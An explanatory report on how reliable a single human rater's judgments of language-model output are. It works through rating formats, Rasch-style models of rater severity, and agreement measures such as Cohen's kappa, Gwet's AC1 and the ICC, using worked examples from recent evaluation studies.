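# How reliable is a single human rater's judgment of machine-generated text?

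## What a single rating contains

In human evaluation, people read the output of a language model (a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of it) and judge how good it is. Developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Researchers use it to show that a new method beats an old one, and to check automated measures of quality, which can miss faults that any reader would notice. A rater is a person who makes these judgments, and an item is what the rater judges at one time, which may be a single output, a marked passage or a pair of outputs. Many evaluations assign several raters to every item. In a single-rater design, only one person judges each item, and the same person may judge the whole set.

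Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer customers' emails by training it further on a small set of the company's own examples. The new version's replies pass automated checks for length, correct order numbers and banned phrases. Then one employee reads sixty of them in an afternoon and reports that they are worse than the old version's and templated, meaning that they repeat the same phrases, sentence patterns and overall structure. Each opens with thanks and an apology, gives two numbered steps, and closes with an invitation to write again.

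The rater has claimed that the text is repetitive and that it is worse. A colleague could confirm the repetition by counting, but "worse" is a judgment, and its reliability depends on what she based it on.

### Three ways to ask

A rating usually takes one of three forms. In a pairwise preference, the rater sees an old and a new reply to the same complaint side by side and might pick the old one (some designs also allow a tie). For a numerical score, she sees one reply and might give it 3 out of 5 for helpfulness. For a yes/no flag, she sees one reply and might answer yes to "Does this read like a form letter?"

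Scores are the most common type of rating. In their literature review *Text Generation*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) counted 22 papers from 2017 to 2023 that used a numbered rating scale, ten that used pairwise comparison and three that used yes/no questions.

Scores, flags and preferences depend to different degrees on the rater's private standard. To give a 3, she has to decide where 3 ends and 4 begins. A flag needs only one boundary, but a rater who sets it low may flag half the replies where a colleague flags a tenth. A preference needs only a boundary between a real difference and a tie. It is less clear whether the choice of form changes the final ranking of systems. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites work from 2010 that argued that rating scales are unintuitive and produce low agreement, and that preferences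 partly fix this. It also cites two later comparisons in which scores and relative judgments ranked systems similarly.

### The parts of a score

A simple way to write down what goes into the score that rater $r$ gives to text $i$ is

$$\text{score}_{ir} = \text{quality}_i - \text{severity}_r + \text{taste}_{ir} + \text{moment}_{ir}$$

Quality is the rating the text would get from readers in general. Severity is the rater's habit of scoring low or flagging many faults, whatever the text. Taste is her liking or dislike for this particular text, beyond what other raters feel. When her taste applies consistently to everything one system writes, it is a rater-by-system interaction. The last term covers anything that would differ if she judged the same text again tomorrow, such as tiredness, a misclick, or the influence of a bad reply she had just read.

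Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, have a more careful version of the first half of this equation. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied one, the many-facet Rasch model, to a public collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated these from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The model gives the log-odds that a rater chooses score $c+1$ over the score just below it:

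$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho_r$ the severity of the rater, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of earning high marks on that dimension, and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of that step up the scale. If $\theta_i$ is 1 and both $\delta_d$ and $\tau_c$ are 0, a rater with severity 0 is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one. A rater with severity 1 is equally likely to give either score to the same summary.

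The formula has no term for taste or for the moment of rating, so both end up in the residual, the gap between the model's predicted score and the rater's actual score. Even after accounting for quality, severity, dimension and scale steps, the root-mean-square error for the human ratings was 0.89 points on a five-point scale. Cong and colleagues warn that residuals may also reflect poor model fit or structure the model omits. When they split the cases at the median, 57% of the coherence cases fell in the half with larger residuals, compared with 43% of the relevance cases. Coherence is the closest of the four dimensions to a complaint about structure, so there is mild reason to expect large residuals in verdicts like the employee's.

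Severity in this model is one fixed number per rater. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to ratings of hateful comments, also gives each rater a single severity term that is added to the others. A strict rater therefore shifts all the texts down together without changing their order. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) objects that severity may vary with whom or what the rater is judging and with the order of the cases. In this report's terms, a rater who is stricter with some texts than with others has a taste, and one who applies the same standard differently over time shows drift.

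### What one rater's data can separate

One rater's scores are not enough to separate her severity from the general quality of the texts. In the Rasch formula, adding 1 to both the quality of every text and the rater's severity leaves every prediction unchanged. An average score of 2.4 from the employee could mean that the replies are poor or that she is a hard marker.

A direct comparison gets round this. Both replies meet the same severity, and subtraction removes it. Taste survives the subtraction, as a made-up example shows, in which the two replies are equally good but the employee takes half a point off for stock openings:

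| | Old reply | New reply | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Severity | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Taste | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Her score | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

If she had no such dislike and the new reply really were half a point worse, her scores would still be 3 and 2.5. The company can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

Having the same rater judge more items reduces a different kind of error. Over sixty pairs, the effects of her slips and moods tend to cancel, provided that she sees the two systems in mixed order. Otherwise, drift in her standards can look like a difference between the systems. Her overall preference then reflects the difference in quality plus her lasting taste for one system, and sixty more pairs would only measure that sum more precisely. The company would become very sure that she prefers the old model, but it would learn nothing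 about whether anyone else does.

Showing her some items a second time isolates the effect of the moment, since her taste and severity should stay roughly the same. The company needs other raters to separate her taste from the quality of the text. Even with several raters, if each judges each item only once, a rater's taste for a particular item can't be separated from the effect of the moment. Generalizability theory, a statistical framework that divides the variation in scores among its sources, combines the two in such designs. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) crosses models with raters, and its formula has to combine the model-by-rater interaction and the residual error in one term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) divides the variation in writing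 scores into seven components, based on the writer, the task, the rater and their interactions, and also includes the residual error in the highest-order interaction. A rater's lasting taste for a whole system is easier to measure than a taste for one text, because each additional text from that system provides another observation of it.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a judgment would repeat, either with the same rater on another day or with a different rater. Validity is how well the judgment measures what the evaluation is meant to measure, which here is quality. A judgment can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilos too heavy.

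Raters can judge text consistently without judging it accurately. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which ratings of several aspects of a summary, including informativeness, rose and fell with its length. A rater who always picks the longer text would be perfectly consistent and would agree with every other rater who does the same. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that evaluators given no guidance mostly attended to surface fluency. Adding more such evaluators would make the average rating steadier without making it a better measure of whether the content was correct.

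Evaluations often don't define quality. Gehrmann and colleagues report that an earlier survey collected 478 questions about quality from text-generation papers, and 279 of them came with no definition of the criterion. Papers also used the same word for different things, with "fluency" covering 15 different criteria.

The employee who judged the replies "worse" read sixty of them in an afternoon, while a customer reads one. Stock phrasing that irritates a reader by the twentieth reply may go unnoticed in the first. Her verdict could therefore be repeatable, and her colleagues could share it, without describing anything a customer would experience. If the company cares about how the replies look in bulk, for example to a journalist or its own support staff, then her way of reading is the right one.

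Gehrmann and colleagues point out that raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, since people value different things in a text and start from different points of reference. The equation above leaves this out, because it treats quality as a single number that belongs to the text and taste as a deviation from that number. If half the customers like a predictable format and half find it cold, "what readers in general think" is an average of two opposing opinions, and that average depends on which readers the company counts.

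### Who relies on one rater, and why

Studies usually use few raters for practical reasons. Careful reading is slow. In one exercise that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, checking the accuracy of a 300-word text took a rater 20 to 30 minutes, and each text cost about US$30. At that pace, one person would need 33 to 50 hours to check a hundred texts. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) also notes that experts are hard to recruit, so studies that need them end up with few evaluators. And a developer who has to choose between two versions of a model this afternoon can ask a colleague, whereas recruiting and briefing a panel takes days.

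The field has long used small panels of evaluators. A 2021 survey cited by Gehrmann and colleagues found that 39% of papers used one to five evaluators. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) examined a different sample of 173 papers and found that 62% used one to five, with a median of three per study. Both percentages combine single-rater studies with those that used two to five raters, so they cannot show how common single-rater studies were.

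The human rater's job has since changed. Researchers increasingly have one language model grade the output of another, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 text-generation papers and found such judges in under 1% of them before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 43% included human evaluation and only 16% checked the automated judge against people. Such a check may rely on one person.

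In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe in words what activates particular internal features of a language model, and had GPT-4.1-mini grade each description against a reference. To validate this grader, one person who had not seen the material before compared 100 pairs of descriptions, choosing the better of the two or calling a tie. They asked for preferences because a person and a model "may operate with different baselines". This is the problem of severity, and their design removes it. The person and the grader agreed exactly on 64 pairs and took opposite sides on three. In the other 33, one of them saw a tie and the other did not. With partial credit for near misses, agreement rises to 81.25%, which the main text reports as human agreement. Having only three reversals is reassuring about the grader, as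 long as this rater resembles other people. The 36 mismatches could come from the grader, the rater's taste or her momentary lapses, and one pass by one person cannot show how many came from each.

In a second case, each language had a single rater. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others, and used GPT-5-mini to judge which response was more helpful. Three unpaid volunteers with annotation experience, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, checked the judge on roughly 100 pairs per language. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.657, 0.627 and 0.646. When neither the judge nor the volunteer called a tie, they chose the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

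Yoon and colleagues read the similar kappas as a sign that the judge does no worse outside English. That may well be true, but each language has its own rater, so any comparison between languages is also a comparison between people. A judge that was weaker in Korean could still reach a kappa as high as the English one if the Korean volunteer's preferences happened to match its choices. The study also covers Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, for which it had no native-speaker rater. All of these figures, like the 64% from Li and colleagues, measure agreement between a person and a program, so they can't show how much two people would have agreed on the same pairs.

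## How agreement between raters is calculated

There are several ways to calculate how much two raters agree on the same items. From the same judgments, the raters can appear nearly interchangeable by one method and hardly agree at all by another. Working through one real table is the easiest way to see why.

### A table for two raters

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two raters mark uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers that annoyed them. Call the raters A and B. Both judged 989 readable items, and with "unsure" counted as not annoying, each item has a yes/no flag from each rater:

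| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 19 | 72 | 91 |
| A doesn't flag | 47 | 851 | 898 |
| Total | 66 | 923 | 989 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the raters gave the same answer:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{both flag} + \text{neither flags}}{\text{all items}} = \frac{19 + 851}{989} = 0.88$$

Nearly all of this apparently high agreement comes from the 851 items that both raters marked "fine". A third person, C, who marked all 989 items "fine" without reading them would agree with A on 898, or 91%, which is more often than B did.

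Raw agreement also depends on how many labels there are. When Zamaraeva and colleagues kept "unsure" as a separate label, it was 73.6%.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is an attempt to subtract the agreement that comes cheaply. It compares the raters with two imaginary ones who flag at the same rates but pick their items at random. A flagged 9.2% of the items and B flagged 6.7%, so random picking would lead them to flag about 6 of the same items (91 × 66 / 989) and to pass about 838 of the same items (898 × 923 / 989). They would agree on 844 of the 989, or 85%, without having any opinion in common. In general, if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares that each rater flags, the expected agreement is

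$$P_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.880 - 0.854}{1 - 0.854} = 0.18$$

Kappa divides the raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A and B agreed on 26 more items than chance would predict, and the maximum possible was 145 more. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict.

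### Gwet's AC1

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. For two labels,

$$P_e = 2q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the average share flagged by the two raters. The reasoning is that people only guess on some of the items, that a guess between two labels matches half the time, and that guessing is most common when the labels split evenly. If nearly everything gets the same label, the formula treats most of those judgments as easy ones, and so as real agreement.

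Here $q$ is 0.079, so expected agreement is only 0.146:

$$AC1 = \frac{0.880 - 0.146}{1 - 0.146} = 0.86$$

The scores of 0.18 and 0.86 differ only because the first formula estimates chance agreement at 85% and the second at 15%.

### Positive agreement

Positive agreement leaves out the items that neither rater flagged:

$$\frac{2 \times \text{both flag}}{\text{A's flags} + \text{B's flags}} = \frac{2 \times 19}{91 + 66} = 0.24$$

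This measure of agreement does not correct for chance. Two raters flagging at random at these rates would score about 0.08, so 0.24 is low but still three times the chance level.

Negative agreement, the matching figure for the items that the raters passed, is 2 × 851 / (898 + 923), or 0.93. Together, the two figures show that A and B mostly agree about what is acceptable but seldom agree about what is annoying.

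### Which figure to use

The rows below show how each measure behaves when the table changes. The second row replaces B with C, who never flags anything. The third row, also invented, keeps the 119 disagreements between A and B but splits the remaining 870 items evenly, so that both raters flag 435 and neither flags the other 435.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
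| A and B | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| A and C, who never flags | 0.91 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A and B, with about half the items flagged | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

When flags are about as common as passes, the measures give similar results, but they diverge when one label is rare. High raw agreement with a low kappa is common enough to have a name, the "kappa paradox". In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) recommends looking at AC1 in such cases because it is more stable when labels are unbalanced.

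The second row shows a drawback of that stability. When C, an inattentive rater, replaces B, AC1 rises, while kappa and positive agreement correctly drop to zero. AC1 is therefore the wrong measure to rely on when the goal is to find bad text.

Raw agreement is the right figure for some purposes. Suppose the company with the customer emails wants to know how often a second employee would give the same yes/no answer about a reply. If raters there behaved like A and B, they would agree 88% of the time. AC1 suits a similar question about all the decisions together, with a small deduction for agreement from guessing. But if the company plans to rewrite every reply that its one employee flags, it needs to know whether a colleague would have flagged the same ones. B flagged 21% of the 91 items that A flagged, and A flagged 29% of the 66 that B flagged.

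Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on how common each label is. The first and third rows contain the same number of disagreements, yet kappa is 0.18 in one and 0.76 in the other. A study of rare faults will therefore tend to report a lower kappa than a study of common ones, even if its raters are just as careful. Comparing kappas between studies is risky unless each label is about as common in one study as in the other.

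A flagged 91 items and B flagged 66, but A's greater strictness explains very little of their disagreement. If B judged by the same criteria as A and only had a higher threshold for flagging, all 66 of B's flags would fall among A's 91, and kappa would be 0.83. In fact, A passed 47 of the 66 items that B flagged. Zamaraeva and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that the two raters react, at least in part, to different uses.

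### Two more cases of lopsided labels

Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, had native speakers judge whether translated lines met particular requirements, such as using a polite level of Korean. The answers were yes or no, with three raters for each of the languages below. They report raw agreement as the average over pairs of raters, together with Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters:

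| Language | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.0% | 0.093 |
| Bengali | 68.6% | 0.125 |
| Korean | 77.2% | 0.280 |

About 80% of the items got a yes from most raters, so raters would be expected to agree around 67% of the time by chance. Haznitrama and Oh take this to mean that kappa is "deflated even though raw agreement is reasonable", and that the raters weren't answering at random.

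The high prevalence of yes answers explains why 70% raw agreement turns into a kappa of 0.09, but it also makes the 70% look less reasonable. Someone who answered yes every time would match a typical rater on roughly 80% of the items, which is more than the real raters agreed with each other in any of the three languages. The raters may have had good reason to disagree, since they saw only the translation and some of the requirements depended on the original.

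The other case is *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), which asked six language models for Persian equivalents of English idioms. Two native speakers labelled each answer correct, incorrect (a real idiom with the wrong meaning) or hallucinated (no such idiom exists). They agreed most often on Qwen3-235B's answers, at 95.85%, but those answers had the lowest kappa of the six, 0.58. For DeepSeek-R1, raw agreement was lower, at 92.23%, and kappa was much higher, at 0.87.

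Prevalence accounts almost exactly for Qwen's low kappa. In the final labels, 94% of Qwen's answers were hallucinated, so two raters using the labels at those rates would agree about 89% of the time by chance. For DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were more mixed, chance agreement would be about 43%. Hosseini and colleagues add that Qwen's hallucinations were easy to spot, while stronger models produced more borderline cases. So the low kappa doesn't mean that Qwen's answers were hard to judge.

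In another of their tasks, where the models had to supply an idiom for a given meaning, Qwen again had the highest raw agreement (94.0%) and the lowest kappa (0.58). Prevalence can't explain the low kappa this time, because only about 70% of the answers were labelled hallucinated. That puts chance agreement near 54%, so 94% raw agreement should give a kappa of about 0.87. Either the published figures contain an error or the agreement was calculated on a different set of answers. Readers can only make checks like this when a study reports raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

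### More raters, missing ratings and numerical scores

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between exactly two raters who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa extends this to three or more raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, and estimates chance agreement from the overall share of each label. Every item needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different items.

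Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing ratings, so it is useful when each rater has covered only part of the set. It also lets the researcher decide how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 can count as a small disagreement and a 1 against a 5 as a large one. Weighted kappa does something similar for two raters.

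Neither Fleiss' kappa nor Krippendorff's alpha removes the effect of prevalence. Both come to 0.18 on the table for A and B. James describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with complete yes/no data. The two measures actually differ slightly, because alpha pools the raters' labels before it estimates chance agreement, but here they differ only in the third decimal place.

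For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. There are several versions, and the choice matters a great deal. Take some made-up ratings in which variation in quality accounts for 0.5, variation in severity for 0.2, and taste and the moment of rating together for 0.3:

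| What the ICC describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's score, exact value matters | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) | 0.50 |
| One rater's score, only consistency matters | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) | 0.63 |
| The average of four raters, exact value matters | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) | 0.80 |

A paper could report any of these figures as "the ICC". The 0.80 applies to the average of four raters' scores, so quoting it to support one rater's judgment would be a mistake. For a single rater, the relevant figure is 0.50 if the score has to reach a fixed threshold, or 0.63 if only the differences between texts matter.

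The ICC has its own version of the prevalence problem. If the texts are all about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the raters' scores are close together, because there is little real variation for them to pick up. Other measures come out high in this situation. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), two raters scored each of 8,617 texts from 1 to 5. The paper reports agreement of 0.84 on an index that compares the spread in the ratings with the largest spread the scale allows. The average score was 4.3, and when scores bunch near the top like this, the raters can't be far apart very often. Two people who tossed a coin between 4 and 5 for every text would do well on such an index. The 0.84 shows that the raters seldom gave wildly different scores, but it gives little indication of whether they would pick out the same weak texts.

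### Labels such as "moderate"

Papers often describe an agreement figure with a word. The best-known scale for kappa, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, calls values up to 0.20 "slight", then moves up in steps of 0.20 through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect". These boundaries have no mathematical basis, and as James notes, researchers don't all accept them. On this scale, the agreement between A and B is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

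Labels for levels of agreement also change meaning between measures. In psychology and medicine, researchers often want an ICC above 0.75 before they call reliability strong. An ICC of 0.70 would fall short, but a kappa of 0.70 would count as "substantial". James cites work that proposes repeating the rating exercise to see how much agreement the same task produces the second time, as a better standard than fixed cut-offs.

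A single kappa value can also look more exact than it is. The kappa of 0.18 depends heavily on the 19 items that both raters flagged, and a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.27. With only 100 items in the same proportions, the interval would be about −0.11 to 0.47, or from worse than chance to "moderate" agreement.

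James recommends reporting intervals and considers them more informative than p-values. A p-value can show that agreement differs from chance without showing how strong it is. Here the interval excludes zero, so A and B agree more than chance would predict, but even the upper end of the interval indicates only modest agreement.

These intervals show only how much kappa might vary if A and B judged a new set of similar items. They don't cover how it might vary with different raters, and a study with only two raters provides very little evidence about that. The formula also treats the items as independent, but some came from the same papers, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

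### What happens with only one rater

Every formula above needs at least two sets of judgments. Without B's judgments, we would know only that A flagged 91 of 989 items, not whether other raters would flag the same ones.

Calculating kappa requires B's answers on the same items A rated, not just the number of items B flagged. With 91 flags from A and 66 from B, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 66 items, and kappa anything from −0.08 to 0.83.

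Zamaraeva and colleagues give no agreement between raters for a later set of 313 uses, because only rater A has labelled it so far. They present the results for that set as A's alone.

Kappa calculated from one person's first and second passes over the same items measures that person's self-consistency, not how often another person would agree with them.

### Does low agreement discredit an evaluation?

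Disagreement between raters is traditionally considered a problem. If two competent people follow the same instructions and give different answers, any result based on one of them might change with a different rater. Low agreement can also result from fixable problems, such as vague instructions or too little training.

Others think this puts too much weight on agreement. James reviews work that treats disagreement as information about the texts and the raters. Researchers who take this view often prefer to keep the full range of answers rather than reduce them to one label. They also point out that high agreement can be a bad sign, since crude or biased instructions can produce it.

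In *Agreement is Overrated* (2019), Amidei, Piwek and Willis found that most evaluations of generated text fail the usual tests of agreement. They attributed this to natural variation in human language and argued that researchers should report correlation alongside agreement.

Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. Suppose one rater gives three texts 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. They never give the same score, so raw agreement is zero, but their correlation is a perfect 1. The second rater is more severe but puts the texts in the same order, so either rater's scores could be used to rank them.

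James objects that correlation measures association, not reliability in the strict sense, because two raters can be perfectly correlated and still give consistently different scores. Whether this difference matters depends on how the scores are used. Given three replies, a company that sends out every reply scoring 3 or more might send all three using one rater's scores but only two using the other's.

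Haznitrama and Oh asked raters to score from 1 to 5 how meaningful each of their requirements was. They chose Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, as their main measure of agreement because raters differed in severity. The averages of the three Korean raters did range from 2.40 to 3.68, but severity can't explain everything they attribute to it. For one pair of Bengali raters, Spearman's correlation was 0.37 while Pearson's, which uses the scores themselves, was 0.01. If one rater scored everything lower by the same amount, neither correlation would change, so the gap must come from something else. One possibility is that scores were mostly near the top of the scale, which gave a few low ones too much influence on Pearson's correlation.

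Correlation only helps with disagreements that come from severity, not with disagreements about which texts are bad. If A's and B's flags are coded as 1 and 0, the correlation between them is 0.18, the same as kappa, which suggests that the low kappa is not a quirk of the measure.

A better defence of evaluations with low agreement is that the claim may be about the systems rather than individual texts. For example, two employees might each read 100 old replies and 100 new ones. Each flags 5 old replies and 20 new ones as faulty, but they have no old replies in common and only 4 new ones. Chance alone would be expected to produce an overlap of 4 among the new replies, so kappa for those replies is 0. Their flags are useless as a guide to which replies need rewriting. Yet both employees flagged four times as many new replies as old ones, and that comparison doesn't depend on their agreeing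 about any particular reply.

This defence only works if someone has checked that the raters agree on which system is better. Two people with low agreement on individual texts may still both prefer the old version, or they may consistently prefer opposite versions. In the second case, the company's decision would depend on which rater it asked.

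## How often raters agree about generated text

In one comparison of machine-written research reports, two experts who read the same pair agreed on which was better about seven times in ten. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to judge long, cited reports written by programs that search the web. Three of these experts read each of 5,651 pairs and picked the better report, with no option to call a tie.

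Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (random guessing would give 50%), and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs (random guessing would give 25%). Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Prevalence doesn't distort this kappa, because the reports appeared in random order, so neither answer should have been much more common.

The same votes give a higher figure when each is compared with the majority. All three votes match the majority when the experts agree, and two of the three match when they don't, so 86% of all votes matched. Chance would give 75%, because each expert's own vote helps form the majority. Researchers could therefore report 58%, 71% or 86% for the same votes, so readers comparing two studies have to check that both use the same measure.

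### What 71% implies for one expert

For a single-rater design, the useful question is how often one person's choice matches what most such people would choose. Suppose that for every pair, a share $m$ of all similar experts would pick the more popular report. One expert picks it with probability $m$, and two experts agree with probability

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

Setting this equal to 0.714 gives $m = 0.83$, so one expert would match the majority view on 83% of the pairs.

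That calculation assumes that every pair is equally divisive. The same 71.4% would arise if all experts agreed on 43% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 57%. One expert's vote would then predict another's perfectly on the first group and no better than chance on the second. Three votes per pair can't distinguish these situations, because in both, all three experts would agree on 57% of the pairs, which is almost exactly the share observed.

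Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any program that learns to predict these choices. Their best program reached 65.7%, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs, which would mean the program is nearly as good as the data allow. But they scored it against the majority vote of three experts, which is steadier than a single expert's vote. If experts split 83% to 17% on every pair, a program that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three on 92% of pairs. The limit would be as low as 71% only if all the disagreement came from pairs that split experts evenly.

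### Agreement about conversation

Agreement on conversational text is similar after correcting for chance. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,702 scenarios, tested how well language models handle social situations, such as two former colleagues meeting after one has become much more successful. Two models each wrote a reply for the same character, and at least three trained raters compared the replies. They could choose either reply, "both good" or "both poor".

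All three raters gave the same answer on 39.2% of the items, two of the three did on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. These figures imply that two raters agreed about 57% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues call the consistency high, comparing the 39.2% with the 6.25% expected if raters picked among the four options at random.

Random picking among four equal options is a weak standard, though, because raters didn't use the options equally. They chose B in 43.6% of votes and A in 39.2%, leaving 17% for the two kinds of tie. Raters who chose at random in those proportions would all agree on about 14% of the items, and any two of them would agree about 36% of the time. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.32, a little below the figure for research reports. The raters clearly agreed more often than chance would predict, but by much less than a comparison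 of 39% with 6% suggests.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) used five raters per item. Professional writers composed everyday dialogues, such as a customer choosing a phone, and models wrote the next line at each point. Raters compared the model's line with the human writer's, scoring similarity of content from 1 to 5 and similarity of style on three levels. They also marked whether the model's line was a reasonable continuation. The two similarity scores measure likeness to a human reply rather than quality, so a model could write a better line than the human and score badly on them.

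All five raters gave the same score on about a quarter of the items, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33 across pairs of raters. Subasic and colleagues call this agreement moderate, although it is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

| | Raters per item | Items | Answer options | All raters agree | All agree by chance, options equally common | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 3 | 5,651 | 2 | 58% | 25% | 0.43 |
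| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 5,702 | 4 | 39% | 6% | about 0.32 (estimated above) |
| Subasic and colleagues | 5 | 30,715 | 5, 3 or 2, depending on the question | about 25% | 0.2%, 1% or 6% | 0.33 |

Full agreement, as the column shows, was much less common among the raters of dialogue than among the raters of reports, partly because there were five raters instead of three. Each extra person is another chance for someone to disagree. With five experts per pair, full agreement in the research-report study would have fallen from 58% to between 39% and 46%, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread across pairs.

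### Twenty-five opinions of one text

Collecting many more votes per item shows whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did this for open-ended requests, which have many acceptable answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time." They took 15 responses to each of 50 requests and had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses per request, for a total of 12,500 judgments. In these comparisons, raters could strongly or weakly prefer one response, or judge the two about equal.

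Jiang and colleagues summarise the spread of the 25 answers with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer $k$. Entropy is 0 when all 25 give the same answer and 1 when they split evenly between two answers. It reaches 2.32 when each of five possible answers gets five votes.

Entropy was mostly high for the pairs, and on some pairs raters split their votes almost evenly across all the options. Ratings of single responses showed a similar tendency. But the spread varied widely between items, which fits a mixture of clear and contested items better than a constant level of disagreement. A single rater is therefore more likely to give an unrepresentative verdict on some texts than on others, and that rater's answers don't show which texts are contested.

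Entropy is the same when ratings split evenly between 4 and 5 as when they split evenly between 1 and 5, so high entropy doesn't always mean serious disagreement.

### Where agreement is high

Raters sometimes agree closely. Hosseini and colleagues found a kappa of 0.87 for one model's Persian idioms, but the question had a correct answer, which a fluent speaker could usually recognise or look up.

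Wang and colleagues also found high agreement. Three experts labelled and cross-checked 152 of the social items, and a randomly chosen rater then judged each one independently. The rater chose the experts' label from four options 83.6% of the time. Matching these labels wasn't trivial, since the four language models tested in the study matched them only 43% to 45% of the time.

The 83.6% is close to a similar figure in the main data, where two raters agreed 57% of the time but about 81% of votes matched the majority on items that had one. The independent rater matched the label slightly more often than that, without having helped to choose it. Cross-checking may also have made the labels more dependable, or left fewer contested items in the set. With 152 items, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way.

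One rater's judgments can match a careful group's consensus fairly well and still often differ from any other single rater's, because the other rater also departs from the consensus.

### Whether raters can check the claims

Lv and colleagues break their agreement figures down by topic. I have converted each kappa into approximate raw agreement, using 50% as the chance level:

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
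|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.50 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.37 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.35 | 67% |

They attribute the differences to how far experts can verify the content. If an expert notices that a report cites a repealed law, most other experts would accept that as a reason to reject it, but an expert who finds an essay on painting superficial may not persuade anyone.

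This explanation is plausible, but the effect is modest. Agreement was only eight points higher for law than for arts, and two experts still disagreed about legal reports a quarter of the time. One reason may be that a filtering step had already removed reports with evident factual errors, so checking facts was less likely to settle which report was better. Agreement may also have been higher in law because the two reports in a legal pair tended to differ more in quality.

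Raters at the company with the customer emails should agree much more often about a wrong refund deadline than about a stock apology. If the employee's verdict of "worse" is based on errors like the wrong deadline, a colleague can verify it quickly.

### How different the two texts are

The size of the difference between two texts probably matters more than the topic. Suppose that raters vary in how much they favour one text over the other, and that these preferences follow a bell curve centred on the real difference in quality. Measuring that difference in standard deviations of the raters' preferences gives the following:

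| Difference in quality | Raters who prefer the better text | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |

The same raters, working with equal care throughout, agree only at chance level in some rows and almost unanimously in others. An agreement figure therefore depends on what is being compared as much as on the raters.

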